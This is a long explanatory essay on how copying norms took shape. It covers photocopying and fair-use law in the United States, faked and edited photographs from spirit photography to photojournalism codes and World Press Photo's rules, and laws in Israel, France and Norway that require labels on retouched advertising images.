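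The sales figures are weaker evidence than the majority believed. American spending on medical research grew from about $160 million in 1950 to $2.7 billion in 1970, so the journals might have grown even faster without photocopying. The NIH library bought two copies of each journal for an organisation with 4,000 professional staff. But the company's case had weaknesses too. It paid its authors nothing, some of them testified in favour of photocopying, and government grants had helped fund the research in four of the eight articles.

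The Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal. Justice Harry Blackmun took no part, and in February 1975 the other eight justices split evenly. The libraries' victory stood, but the justices gave no opinion and set no precedent for other courts.

### Is copying fair because everyone does it?

The majority also argued from custom. Everyone accepted that a scholar could copy an article by hand or ask a secretary to type it out. Libraries had been photographing articles for at least fifty years, and the 1935 agreement showed that many people thought this was allowed. In 1956 Congress had told NLM to provide material by "photographic or other copying procedures", and in 1965 it had offered medical libraries grants for copying machines. Publishers had hardly complained until the late 1950s or early 1960s. The majority concluded that library copying had started out fair, and the remaining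 question was whether its growth had made it unfair.

The company's president answered that the agreement was irrelevant because its drafters had been thinking of blueprints, Photostats and microfilm. He also said that the association that signed it no longer existed, that Williams & Wilkins had never belonged to it, and that its members had published books, not journals. Davis added that the agreement itself condemned copies made in place of a purchase.

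The dissenters' more general reply was that a new machine can turn an old custom into a different practice. Few people copy much by hand because it is hard work. Quoting a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, Cowen noted that each person may rightly think one more machine copy will do no harm, while thousands of such decisions together do an author a good deal of harm.

This reply is persuasive. A publisher who ignores a few Photostats has agreed only to those few, so it would be unfair to treat that tolerance as permission for a million pages a year. If it counted as permission, owners would have to protest against every harmless use in case a machine later made it harmful. Custom is better evidence of permission for a single copy that a researcher would otherwise have written out by hand. It is much weaker evidence for copies requested by drug companies and other private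 organisations, which made about 12 percent of NLM's requests.

The custom was also less settled than the majority thought. By Bicchieri's test it was not clearly a norm, because librarians knew that other libraries copied articles but were unsure that publishers approved. Rogers predicted in 1957 that the matter would "sooner or later" reach a court. A manual of the government department responsible for both libraries described making single copies for scholars as widespread but generally forbidden by copyright.

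The majority did not need to rely on custom, because the company had failed to prove that copying had cost it sales. Weinberg, writing while the case was before the Supreme Court, thought publishers had never shown that photocopying was destroying the journals. She thought they were really arguing that photocopying fees could save the journals. Research funding was falling, paper and printing cost more, and low-circulation journals needed money from any source.

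### Congress sets some numbers

The Court of Claims had called its decision a "holding operation" until Congress acted. The Copyright Office had been studying a new law since 1955, and in 1961 it proposed letting libraries supply single copies for research. According to the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works' *Final Report*, a later draft of this rule failed because one side thought it would permit illegal copying and the other thought it would forbid legal copying. A separate dispute over cable television then held up the whole bill in Congress.

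According to the American Historical Association, the tied vote in the Supreme Court made both sides more willing to compromise. The Copyright Act of 1976 put fair use and its four considerations into a statute for the first time and listed "multiple copies for classroom use" among its examples. Another section let libraries supply single copies of articles for private study, but not when the copying was "systematic".

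These words were too vague for a teacher standing at a copier, so representatives of schools, authors and publishers agreed on numbers in March 1976. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Reproduction of Copyrighted Works by Educators and Librarians* (2003) reprints their guidelines. A teacher could make one copy of a chapter, an article, a short story or a chart for research or for preparing a class. Copies for the pupils, at most one each, had tighter limits:

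| What the teacher copied | Limit |
|---|---|
| A poem | The whole poem if under 250 words and on no more than two pages, or 250 words of a longer one |
| An article, story or essay | The whole piece if under 2,500 words |
| An excerpt from other prose | 1,000 words or 10 percent, whichever is less, but always at least 500 words |
| Charts and pictures | One per book or issue |
| Work by one author | One short piece or two excerpts a term |
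| One collection or journal volume | Three items a term |
| All such copying for one course | Nine times a term |

The last three limits did not apply to current news. Teachers could also copy material only if they had decided to use it too late to ask for permission, and they could not copy the same item again the next term. They could not compile copies into an anthology, copy workbooks, or charge students more than the cost of copying.

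The national commission on new technology wrote the library guidelines after consulting both sides. Under the guidelines, a library counted as avoiding a subscription if, in one calendar year, it received six or more photocopies from other libraries of articles published in the same journal within the last five years. The commission set no number for older articles. Libraries had to keep records of their requests for three years after the year in which they made them.

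University teachers disliked the classroom limits, since a 2,500-word article is very short for a history or law seminar. The American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Law Schools both protested. Congress answered that the guidelines described the minimum that teachers could safely copy, and that other copying might still be fair.

The guidelines were written as a safe harbour, setting a minimum of permitted copying, but publishers treated them as a maximum. From 1980 they sued copy shops, universities and professors, and offered to give up damages if the defendants accepted the guidelines as binding. Every defendant settled. New York University wrote the guidelines into its own rules, and the publishers' association sent the university's policy to other universities with a warning that it would pursue them too. On some campuses, the guidelines became the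 rule.

### Kinko's, Texaco and the price of permission

Publishers also needed a convenient way to collect money. In 1965 the head of the Copyright Office had suggested a clearinghouse where people could get permission for larger amounts of copying. Publishers opened the Copyright Clearance Center in 1978, the year the new act took effect. It sold permission to copy on behalf of many publishers, so a library no longer had to write to each of them. At first few universities wanted to pay, because they believed their copying was already lawful.

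By then many professors were putting together "course packs", bound photocopies of chapters and articles that students bought from a commercial copy shop. Eight publishers sued Kinko's, the largest chain, over twelve excerpts of up to 110 pages in packs for students in New York. Kinko's argued that it was serving education and that publishers had known about its business for years. In 1991 Judge Constance Baker Motley ruled against the company. She found that the students' purpose was educational, but that Kinko's was selling copies for profit and the packs competed with the publishers' books. She ordered it to pay $510,000 in damages.

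The Texaco case was much closer to *Williams & Wilkins*. The oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles and kept them in their files, as the government's researchers had done. Both sides agreed to examine the files of one scientist, Donald Chickering, and eight articles he had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that copying them was not fair use. Texaco was a business, it had taken whole articles, and Chickering had mostly copied them to keep for later.

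The most contested point was how to count the publishers' loss. They could not show that Texaco would have bought many more subscriptions, but they had lost the licence fees it would have paid. In 1973 the Court of Claims had refused to count lost fees, on the grounds that a publisher has a right to charge a fee only if the copying is unfair. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting in the Texaco case, made the same objection. The majority answered that a court may count fees from a market that already exists, and that the Copyright Clearance Center had created one.

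Jacobs was right that the argument is circular, but the majority had a practical reason for its answer. A ban on copying may leave people without the article if permission is hard to buy, but if it is easy to buy, they only have to pay for it. However, this reasoning lets publishers narrow what counts as fair copying by offering to sell permission for it.

The Kinko's and Texaco rulings both concerned businesses, and neither settled what a student could copy alone at a library machine. Under the 1976 Act, a library that posts a copyright notice at an unsupervised copier is not liable for what its readers do there. The reader may still be liable, but according to Weinberg, copyright owners had never worried much about this kind of copying.

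### Secret reports and unpublished letters

In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, took a secret government history of the Vietnam War out of his office in batches and photocopied it at night at a friend's advertising agency. One set of copies of the roughly 7,000-page study would have cost him about $14,000 at the 1930s price of two dollars a page. The *New York Times* began publishing the study, known as the Pentagon Papers, in June 1971, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to stop the newspapers from publishing it.

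Copyright does not cover American government documents, so prosecutors charged Ellsberg with theft and espionage instead. He had returned the originals, so a trial might have settled whether a person can steal a document by copying it. But in 1973 the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

The person who receives a letter owns only the paper, not the right to publish its contents, as Warren and Brandeis knew well. In the 1980s the biographer Ian Hamilton read letters by the novelist J. D. Salinger in university libraries, where the recipients or their families had deposited them. When Salinger objected to Hamilton's quotations, Hamilton paraphrased most of them. Salinger sued him and his publisher, Random House, and in 1987 a federal appeals court blocked the book. It held that unpublished writing is normally strongly protected against claims of fair use, and that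 Hamilton's paraphrases were close enough to the letters to count as copying.

Salinger wanted privacy and had no plans to sell the letters, but he won under copyright law. Copyright protected less than Warren and Brandeis had hoped, because the appeals court let Hamilton report facts from the letters as long as he did not copy Salinger's way of expressing them. Historians and publishers still feared that the ruling would make biographies impossible. In 1992 Congress amended the fair use section, which the U.S. Copyright Office reprints, to say that a work's being unpublished does not by itself rule out fair use.

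### Locked copiers in the Soviet Union

American law did not restrict access to photocopiers, and legal disputes were about how people used them. The Soviet government did control access, because it was more concerned about what people might read than about publishers' income. Offices and institutes typically kept photocopiers in locked rooms, where staff needed permission to use them and had to record what they copied. People who wanted to circulate banned writing typed it out with several sheets of carbon paper, passed on the copies and hoped that readers would type more. They called this *samizdat*, or self-publishing.

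The government used guards and locked copiers to stop people from copying forbidden texts, but this did not create a shared norm against it. The typists knew that the state disapproved of their copying, while many of their friends admired them for it. The rule lasted only as long as the government enforced it.

The physicist Vladimir Fridkin built a working photocopier at a Moscow institute in 1953, six years before the 914. Colleagues came to his office to copy articles from foreign journals. By his own account, the security service had the machine destroyed a few years later because someone might use it to copy prohibited material.

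## Faked and edited photographs, from composites to Photoshop

A faked photograph can mislead people because it shows something the camera never recorded, whereas photocopiers upset publishers by copying pages accurately. Photographers have faked pictures since the early decades of the medium, but for more than a century hardly anyone wrote rules against it. American press photographers wrote one in 1990, when computers were replacing the darkroom, but most other people have never adopted it for their own pictures.

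### Mumler's ghosts

William Mumler sold portraits in Boston and New York that showed a faint figure behind the customer. He claimed the figures were spirits of the dead, and in 1869 the New York authorities charged him with fraud. The case went to a preliminary hearing, often mistakenly called a trial, at which a magistrate decides whether the evidence justifies going further.

According to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*, the hearing lasted seven days. A former judge who was a spiritualist testified for Mumler. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him, saying he had bought some of Mumler's pictures to exhibit as examples of humbug.

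Several photographers explained how to produce the same effect. In *New York Correspondence*, a report for the trade journal *Philadelphia Photographer*, Hull gave special credit to Oscar Mason. Mason copied a figure onto a small piece of mica, a transparent mineral, and mounted it on a stick. He could slip it into the camera while focusing, so that the figure appeared on the plate with the sitter, and then remove it unseen. At least six people who knew there was a trick watched him work and failed to spot it.

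Justice Dowling let Mumler go. He was "morally convinced" that Mumler had used trickery, but he held that the prosecution had not proved how. Hull was furious because Dowling had refused to order the seizure of Mumler's equipment. The prosecution had shown that one "spirit", who appeared in pictures from both cities, was a living person.

On 4 May 1869 a New York photographers' society, the Photographic Section of the American Institute, voted without dissent to condemn such methods of "working upon the credulous and uninitiated". The photographers objected to cheating customers, not to combining pictures, which Mason had just done for the court. The resolution was not binding, and Mumler went back to selling spirit photographs, though he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence.

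### Women's heads on other bodies

In 1888, the year the Kodak went on sale, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported that Anthony Comstock had arrested an amateur photographer. According to Smithsonian magazine, the man had been selling pictures that put "the heads of innocent women on the undraped bodies of other females". These pictures were much like the sexual deepfakes that spread from 2017, apart from the technique.

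Comstock campaigned against obscenity, and obscenity law covered the nudity, so it could have applied just as well to an unaltered picture of a willing model. The women whose faces the man used might have had a stronger libel case than people in unwanted snapshots, because the composites were false and so truth would have been no defence. But the arrest seems to have produced no rule about using someone's face in a composite.

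### "I believe in faking"

At about this time, many Americans used the word "fake" without embarrassment. Tucher (2017), in *I believe in faking*, finds that between about 1885 and 1910 it usually meant a modest embellishment that made a news story or photograph more vivid. An 1894 handbook for young reporters approved of "truth in essentials, imagination in non-essentials". Reporters said they could hardly be expected not to invent details when an important wedding took place less than an hour before the deadline. By the late 1890s journalists had begun to think of themselves as professionals, and boasting about invented details had become disreputable. Even the sensational papers publicly rejected faking, though some reporters kept doing it.

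Commercial photographers took up the word "faking" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1902 one of them told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking," and the audience reportedly responded with enthusiasm. Portrait photographers had a practical reason to agree, because their customers expected them to remove wrinkles and blemishes with pencils and brushes. In 1897 a weary portraitist wrote that if a sixty-year-old customer wanted to look thirty, the photographer should come as close as he could, since the customer was paying.

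Meanwhile, newspapers were starting to print photographs. *Ethics in Photojournalism* (Bersak, 2006) dates the first ones in the *New York Times* to 1896. Tucher argues that the quarrel over faking then helped to define photojournalism as a new profession, whose members refused to do the faking that portrait photographers did every day.

### The *Evening Graphic*

The *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid published from 1924 to 1932, did not respect that boundary and became famous for pictures of events that no camera had recorded. Its art department posed models, often members of staff, and pasted the heads of real people onto their bodies. American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around* (1982) credits most of this work to Harry Grogin, the assistant art director, who sometimes merged as many as twenty photographs. The subjects included executions, divorce hearings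 and, according to the teaching site History Matters, the 1926 operation from which the film star Rudolph Valentino never recovered.

The editors called these pictures "composographs" and claimed that this label kept them true to the paper's slogan, "Nothing but the Truth". Stepno's *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality* reproduces the front page of 17 March 1927, which shows Valentino meeting the singer Enrico Caruso in the afterlife. According to the caption, the picture followed a psychic's description.

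Frank Mallen, the paper's photo editor, later insisted that the composites were never meant to deceive anyone. That is plausible for the picture of heaven, but less so for a courtroom scene, which a hurried reader could easily have mistaken for a real photograph. Still, after months of reading the *Graphic* and its critics, Stepno found that the loudest complaints were about nudity and bedroom scenes on the front page. He suggests that readers did not yet expect news photographs to be truthful, and came to expect this after the picture magazines of the 1930s and the photography of the Second World War, though he admits that this is hard to test.

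The *Graphic* reached a circulation of 350,000, but advertisers were wary of it. It renounced composites in a last attempt to become respectable, but went bankrupt in 1932. Faked photographs continued to appear after it closed. In 1950 opponents of Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland distributed one that showed him listening to the Communist leader Earl Browder, and he lost his seat.

### The pyramids on the cover

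Composites took skill and patience until the early 1980s, when magazines and newspapers began buying computers that could alter photographs. The machines were very expensive, and Scitex made the most popular ones. In February 1982 *National Geographic* ran a cover photograph of a camel train passing the pyramids at Giza. Gordon Gahan had taken a horizontal picture, and the staff moved two pyramids closer together to fit the vertical cover.

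According to the Hoax Museum's *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, readers might never have known about the change if Gahan had not complained. The magazine's editor, Wilbur Garrett, argued that it falsified nothing because it only showed the scene as Gahan would have seen it from slightly further along. The picture editor Fred Ritchin reported this view in a 1984 article, which is quoted in the Bronx Documentary Center's *Gordon Gahan*.

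Garrett was partly right, since photographers choose where to stand and that choice affects how distant objects line up. But Gahan had not stood in that other place, and nobody told readers that the picture showed a view he had never seen. Garrett's argument would also excuse any alteration that matched what a camera could have recorded from somewhere else.

Gahan had also paid the camel riders to pass in front of his camera again after missing them the first time. This changed the event itself, but it has drawn much less attention than the computer edit, which changed only the width of a gap.

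Tom Kennedy, who became the magazine's director of photography after the incident, called the alteration a mistake that the magazine would not repeat. Its editor, Goldberg (2016), wrote in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* that "a deserved firestorm ensued" and that "it's never OK to alter a photo". The magazine now asks photographers on assignment for raw files, which hold the data straight from the camera's sensor.

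The controversy may have been slow to build. Ritchin recalled on Visura's blog that his 1984 article about the cover, in the *New York Times Magazine*, drew little response from photojournalists and only three letters to the editor, one of them from a literary agent who wanted to represent him. He had hoped the article would lead to a system of labels for altered pictures.

### The rule of 1990

The Associated Press, a news agency that supplies pictures to newspapers around the world, switched to digital processing in 1990. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent the staff a memo that Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* reprints in full. The content of a photograph would "NEVER be changed or manipulated in any way". Staff could use only the established methods of the darkroom:

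- cropping;
- "dodging" and "burning", which lighten or darken part of a print by giving it less or more light;
- adjusting black-and-white tones;
- removing dust spots and scratches.

They were to keep colour correction to a minimum and explain any abnormal colour in the caption.

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional society, approved its *Statement of Principle* in November 1990, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. It revised the statement in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995. Poynter (2002), a journalism institute, dates the adoption to 1991, presumably because of the revision.

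*Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, published by RTDNA, an association of broadcast journalists, reproduces the photographers' statement. The photographers called accuracy their guiding principle and condemned altering "the content of a photograph in any way that deceives the public". They warned that new technology could make such changes "virtually undetectable". They said that the standards for fair and accurate reporting should determine what anyone may do to a photograph electronically, and that changing its "editorial content", "in any degree", breached their association's standards.

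The beginning and end of the statement don't quite agree. If a photographer removes a drinks can from the corner of a picture and admits it in the caption, the edit deceives nobody, so it passes the first test, but it changes the content and fails the last one. The photographers also left "editorial content" undefined, so members had to decide for themselves whether darkening a sky counted as changing it.

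Both texts presented the rule as old. Alabiso wrote that the questions might be new "but the answers all come from old values". A version of the National Press Photographers Association's *Code of Ethics* applies the ban to changes made "electronically or in the darkroom". The profession had rejected faking in principle since the early twentieth century, but darkroom practice was more permissive. W. Eugene Smith, one of the most admired American photojournalists, had spliced negatives together to make some of his pictures.

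Adobe began selling Photoshop in 1990 too. Press photographers therefore had a written rule before most people had a computer that could break it.

### Darker skin, an orange sky and lost jobs

The rule was clearest about moving or removing things. In June 1994 *Time* darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson, a former football star accused of two murders, for its cover, which made his skin look much darker. *Newsweek* ran the same photograph unaltered that week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare them. *Time*'s change affected how readers saw a Black man facing trial, even though it neither added nor removed an object. Changing the gap between the pyramids was trivial by comparison. In 1997 a Swiss tabloid edited a photograph of the site of a massacre in Luxor, Egypt, colouring a pool of water so that it looked like a stream of blood.

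News organisations began to punish photographers who broke the rule:

- **Brian Walski** lost his job at the *Los Angeles Times* in April 2003 over an altered picture from the war in Iraq.
- **Adnan Hajj**, who was covering the war in Lebanon for the Reuters news agency, lost his work there in August 2006 over altered images.
- **Patrick Schneider** of the *Charlotte Observer* lost his job in 2006 after he turned the brownish sky behind a firefighter bright orange.
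- **Allan Detrich** resigned from the *Toledo Blade* in April 2007. He had submitted nearly 80 doctored pictures in fourteen weeks, adding a basketball to one and removing a pair of legs from the background of another. The newspaper learned of the problem from a writer for the NPPA.

Schneider's case is the most useful for dating the rule on tone. The NPPA had already revoked three of his contest awards because he had digitally darkened parts of the pictures. Booraem (2005), in *Practices of Manipulation by Professional Photojournalists*, notes that photographers had been free to dodge and burn heavily in the darkroom. The NPPA had presented its rule as a continuation of darkroom practice, but its contest judges were now applying a stricter standard.

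### What 45 professionals agreed on

In 2014 World Press Photo, a Dutch foundation that runs the largest contest for photojournalists, commissioned a study of whether the industry had common standards. Since 2009 its rules had required entrants to follow "currently accepted standards in the industry", but nobody had checked what those standards were.

For *The Integrity of the Image*, Campbell (2014) approached 95 people in the 19 countries that had sent the most entries to that year's contest. Most were photo directors, senior editors or agency staff, and some were experts in detecting fakes. Of these, 45 people in 15 countries answered, in interviews or by email. He also collected written codes from media organisations and professional associations.

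All 45 considered it unacceptable to add or remove content in a news or documentary picture, and they generally applied the same rule to nature and sports pictures. Most organisations had no written policy, and Campbell received only two from the people he contacted outside North America. Yet those who relied on custom described the same rule as those with a written code. A Russian respondent said their organisation followed the policy "common for the photojournalistic industry".

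These responses are good evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the respondents described both what they did and what they thought others expected. They are weaker evidence of how photographers behaved, because half the people Campbell approached did not reply, and those who did were describing their own standards to a researcher working for a contest.

They agreed much less about tone and colour. Everyone accepted "minor" adjustments and rejected "excessive" ones, but nobody could say where minor became excessive. They decided case by case, often by asking whether a skilled printer could have made the same change in a darkroom. Campbell thought this a poor test, because a skilled printer could make nearly every kind of fake there.

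He also argued that digital cameras had made the comparison obsolete. Each point on a typical sensor measures light through a red, green or blue filter, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points. If four neighbours read 38, 42, 44 and 36, for example, the software can fill in their average, 40. Software calculates two-thirds of the colour values in a digital photograph this way. Campbell concluded that the camera records only data that somebody has to process, so there is no original image to compare with the published one.

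Campbell was right that every digital picture needs processing, but this weakens the rule less than he suggested. An editor can still compare the camera's file with the published picture and see whether someone has removed a person. Campbell accepted that a raw file is reasonable evidence of what the camera recorded. His argument is much stronger for colour, because the raw file does not determine how orange a sky should look.

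Campbell proposed that photographers keep a record of every step, from the commission to the final edit, so that others could check a picture before anyone accused them of faking it. Analysts can also examine a finished picture for signs of faking, such as light falling from inconsistent directions. Hull did this in 1869, when he pointed out that the shadow on a ghost's face was on the opposite side from the shadow on the sitter's.

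### How the contest enforced it

World Press Photo first required original camera files in its 2014 contest, and it disqualified 8 percent of the final entries for manipulation (British Journal of Photography, *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*). In 2015 the jury rejected about a fifth of the entries that reached the second-to-last round: 20 percent according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016), and 22 percent according to Poynter (2015). The jury could find only two worthy winners for the three sports stories prizes. TIME reported that Lars Boering, the managing director, blamed carelessness, and that the foundation did not think anyone had tried to mislead it.

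After consulting photographers during 2015, the foundation wrote a more precise rule on colour. In the 2016 contest it disqualified 29 of 174 finalists. Seven (4 percent) had cloned parts of their pictures, copying one area over another, and 22 (13 percent) had processed them too heavily. This follows the pattern in Campbell's study, since fewer finalists broke the rule against cloning, which everyone could state clearly, than the rule against excessive processing, which nobody could define.

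Several photographers apologised and said they had sent the wrong file, a version they had made for a gallery. Whether or not this was always true, the excuse only made sense if they accepted that news pictures had stricter rules than gallery pictures.

Those rules, described in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, still applied in 2026. They resemble the Associated Press memo but are more detailed, especially about colour.

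| Change | Associated Press, 1990 | World Press Photo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing people or objects | Never | Never, including shadows and marks on a body |
| Cropping | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removing dust and scratches | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lightening and darkening | Usual darkroom methods only | Allowed unless it hides significant content |
| Colour | Minimal correction, with anything abnormal explained in the caption | No significant change of hue |
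| AI tools | Not covered | No generated images or generative fill; limited use of tools such as noise reduction |

World Press Photo excludes entries with added or removed content without asking the jury, but lets the jury decide when changes to colour or tone are in doubt. According to its *Verification process*, two independent analysts compare each entry in the later rounds with the original. A photographer who has only a JPEG, the compressed format that most cameras produce, must also supply the three frames before it and the three after. Outside researchers then check the facts behind the winning pictures.

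In November 2023, World Press Photo announced that it would allow AI-generated images in its Open Format category, which already accepted pictures with added text and graphics, if photographs made with a lens remained central to the work. It explained that a generated image could never be a photograph, because a photograph is "a record of a physical moment". Within days it reversed the decision, citing "honest and thoughtful feedback", according to BOOM's *World Press Photo Contest Adjusts Rules To Exclude AI-Generated Imagery*. The 2027 contest still bans generative fill and fully generated images, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

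Photojournalists took eight years after the pyramid cover to write a rule on digital editing. They objected to the foundation's exception for AI within a few days, partly because they already had a rule that covered it. A rule against adding a basketball to a picture clearly also forbids generating the whole picture.

### Why the public kept retouching

People who would be angry to find a faked picture in a newspaper routinely smooth their own skin in holiday photos, and few see any contradiction. They expect the press to follow a rule against faking that they don't apply to their own pictures.

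Part of the explanation is that news photographers have a shared interest in being believed. The NPPA's code calls credibility "our greatest asset", and when one photographer fakes a scene, readers have reason to doubt the others. Removing a stranger from a family's beach picture doesn't make anyone trust the neighbours' pictures less.

News organisations can also enforce the rule by asking for the original file, dismissing a photographer or no longer buying from an agency. Nobody can do this for private pictures. Photocopying was similar, since librarians could apply the 1935 agreement at their own counters but not at an office copier.

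Portrait customers had been paying for retouching for decades before Photoshop, and editing software let them do it themselves. Press photographers had partly defined their profession by rejecting retouching, so it would be odd to expect their rule to spread to the photographers who did it. Campbell's respondents drew the same line within their own business, saying that there were no policies for fashion and staged portraits and that in fashion anything went. Some countries later legislated on retouching in advertisements.

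Even the photographers treat accuracy as a duty in news photography, not in photography in general. Those who sent gallery versions to the contest applied different norms to the same picture in different settings, much as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would predict.

The press rule also protects the viewer, not the person in the picture. The *Statement of Principle* does not mention the subject's consent, and a photographer who published a humiliating but unaltered picture would not break it. Ordinary people object to some altered pictures, but mainly because the alteration harms someone. They would condemn the man Comstock arrested even if every buyer had known that the bodies were not the women's own.

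Press photographers have sometimes tried to extend their rule to other people. Governments increasingly hand out their own pictures, and newspapers print them. UGA Visual Journalism's *NPPA, WHNPA Statement on Congressional Photo* describes a joint protest by the NPPA and the White House News Photographers Association over an altered official photograph of the Democratic women in the Congress that began in 2013. The two associations could complain, but they had no power to discipline the officials who released the photograph.

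## Labels on retouched bodies in advertising

Press photographers' associations forbid members to alter a news picture in a way that deceives the public. In Israel, France and Norway, an advertiser may slim a model's waist on a computer but must label the picture as retouched.

Legislators in these countries worried less about trust in photographs than about eating disorders, especially among teenage girls who compare themselves with models. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* (2014), a review of public-health measures, calls retouching a risk factor for another risk factor. Retouched pictures may make people less satisfied with their bodies, which may contribute to illness. A label can help only if both effects are real and the label reduces the first.

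### Israel: a label without a penalty

Rachel Adato, a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, first proposed a complete ban on digitally slimming people in advertisements. After negotiating with the minister of industry, trade and employment, she settled for requiring a label. The Knesset passed the law on 19 March 2012, according to the Library of Congress (2012), and it took effect on 1 January 2013.

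According to *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight* (Gutreich, 2017), a report by the Knesset's research centre, anyone in Israel who produces an advertisement and edits a person's image to reduce their body measurements must say so in a prominent place, on at least 7 percent of the advertisement's area. On an A4 page, that is a square with sides of about 6.6 centimetres. The producer must also keep the original photographs until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

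The law also requires models to show a recent doctor's certificate that they are not underweight. Adults need a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5, so a woman 1.70 metres tall must weigh at least 53.5 kilograms.

The law contains no penalty. The first draft included a criminal fine. The second replaced it with a right to bring class actions, and the final text dropped that too. An injured person might still sue for breach of a legal duty, but no ministry was checking compliance. The economy ministry told Gutreich that the law was about illness and belonged with another ministry, while the health ministry said enforcement was a commercial matter.

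Advertisers seem to have largely ignored the law. Law students searched the catalogues and websites of dozens of clothing companies and found one label, in small print at the bottom of a website. Newspaper managers recalled few or no labelled advertisements. The head of a large modelling agency said clients had asked for medical certificates when the law took effect, but almost none still did. The photographer Adi Barkan told The Business of Fashion, "The problem with the Israeli law is that there's no punishment."

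This is strong evidence that labels were rare, but it doesn't show how often advertisers broke the law because, as Gutreich points out, nobody can tell from an unlabelled picture whether someone edited it to make the model look slimmer.

Adato had argued that the law would be useful even without sanctions, because it would start a public discussion and commit modelling agencies to its norms. Israel's association for eating disorders thought awareness had risen, and said people had complained to local authorities about posters of extremely thin models and got the posters taken down. But those complaints were about thinness, and a labelling norm depends on people objecting when a label is missing.

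### France: a fine tied to the advertising budget

A French health law of 26 January 2016 requires commercial photographs of models to carry the words "Photographie retouchée" ("retouched photograph") if someone has used image-processing software to make the model's figure thinner or heavier. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contains this wording and sets 1 January 2017 as the latest start date. The government did not issue the necessary decree until 4 May 2017, and the label became compulsory on 1 October, as Mondaq's *Retouched photo disclaimer becomes mandatory* (2017) explains.

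The decree applies to posters, online advertisements, the press, catalogues and leaflets, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Maigreur excessive* (2017). The label must be easy to read and clearly separate from the advertising message. The official aim, quoted in CMS's *La mention « photographie retouchée » obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017* (2017), was to stop idealised and dangerous images of the body from taking root in people's minds.

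The fine for leaving off the label is €37,500, which can rise to 30 percent of the advertising spending, according to the text reproduced by French Business Law. Gutreich's account of the French rules shows that prison is a possible penalty for employing a model without a medical certificate. Some news reports wrongly said that it also applied to leaving off the label.

In early reactions to the French law, some leading model agencies began to avoid very thin models, and one picture agency stopped using retouched photographs. In 2021 the Norwegian government, which was preparing its own law, still thought it was too early to judge the French one.

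### Norway: one pimple is enough

Norway's parliament approved its labelling rule on 2 June 2021. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 146* (2021) requires both the advertiser and whoever designs an advertisement to label it if retouching "or other manipulation" has changed a body's shape, size or skin. The rule took effect on 1 July 2022, according to Lovdata's *Marketing Control Act* (2009).

Norway's rule goes much further than the other two. Under guidance from the Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces it, removing a single pimple or tattoo is enough to require a label, whether or not the change makes the person prettier. Using a social media filter or adding volume to hair also counts. The rule also covers advertisements that influencers are paid to post. The standard label, which translates as "retouched person advertisement", covers about 7 percent of the picture and normally goes in the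 top left corner. In a film, it must stay on screen throughout, even when the retouched person is not visible.

| Change to the person | Israel | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming the waist on a computer | Label | Label | Label |
| Making a thin model look heavier | No label | Label | Label |
| Erasing a pimple | No label | No label | Label |
| Changing hair colour on a computer | No label | No label | No label |
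| Make-up or cosmetic surgery before the photograph | No label | No label | No label |

Norway's ombudsman for children supported labels but feared that models would come under pressure to have surgery instead of being retouched. The rule treats a surgically altered body as real because the camera recorded it, but a viewer who compares herself with that body may feel no better than if she had seen a retouched one.

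The Consumer Authority can penalize businesses for past breaches that were deliberate or negligent, and either significant or repeated. It can also set a penalty that becomes due if a business disobeys an order. Neither penalty has a fixed amount for retouching. If the authority suspects retouching, the advertiser must prove that there was none, so the authority advises businesses to keep their original files. World Press Photo also asks its contest entrants for original files.

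This solves the problem of the unlabelled picture in principle, but somebody still has to check. *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* (Zubi, 2023) found that very little seemed to have changed several months after the law took effect. The authority was investigating complaints but had fined nobody. In September 2026 it was also stepping up action against influencers who fail to identify advertising at all, with fines of up to 25 million kroner (Hella, 2026, *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame*).

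Denmark considered a similar law. A bill introduced in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, in October 2024 cited a finding that 38 percent of ninth-grade girls edited pictures of themselves before posting them. A parliamentary committee reported in *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om markedsføring* (2025) that parties on both the left and the right wanted to reject the bill. One difficulty was an EU principle under which online businesses are generally subject to the law of the country where they are based. The sponsors acknowledged this in the bill, but argued that there were enough Danish companies and printed advertisements to make a label worthwhile.

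### Do labels protect viewers?

Viewers need to be told when a photograph has been retouched. *Altered Images* describes an experiment in which people looked at an airbrushed photograph, with whitened teeth and no spots or wrinkles, and judged whether it was original. More than half failed to notice the changes, and many of those who did notice could not say what had changed. People who believed that such editing was common were no better at spotting it.

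Telling viewers that an image has been retouched does not necessarily make them feel better. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013) described earlier findings on warning labels as mixed. The researchers showed fashion advertisements to 60 women and used eye tracking to record where they looked. One group saw no label, another saw a general warning, and a third saw a warning that named the altered parts of the body.

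Women in both label groups looked at the label area more often and for longer than women who saw no label, so they had noticed the label. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they looked at any particular part of the body, but the recordings suggested that women who read the specific warning then looked at the part it named. A label saying that the model's thighs had been slimmed could therefore draw viewers' attention to them. This evidence is weak because it came from examples, not from a measured difference between the groups, which had about twenty women each. Eye movements also can't show how the women felt afterwards.

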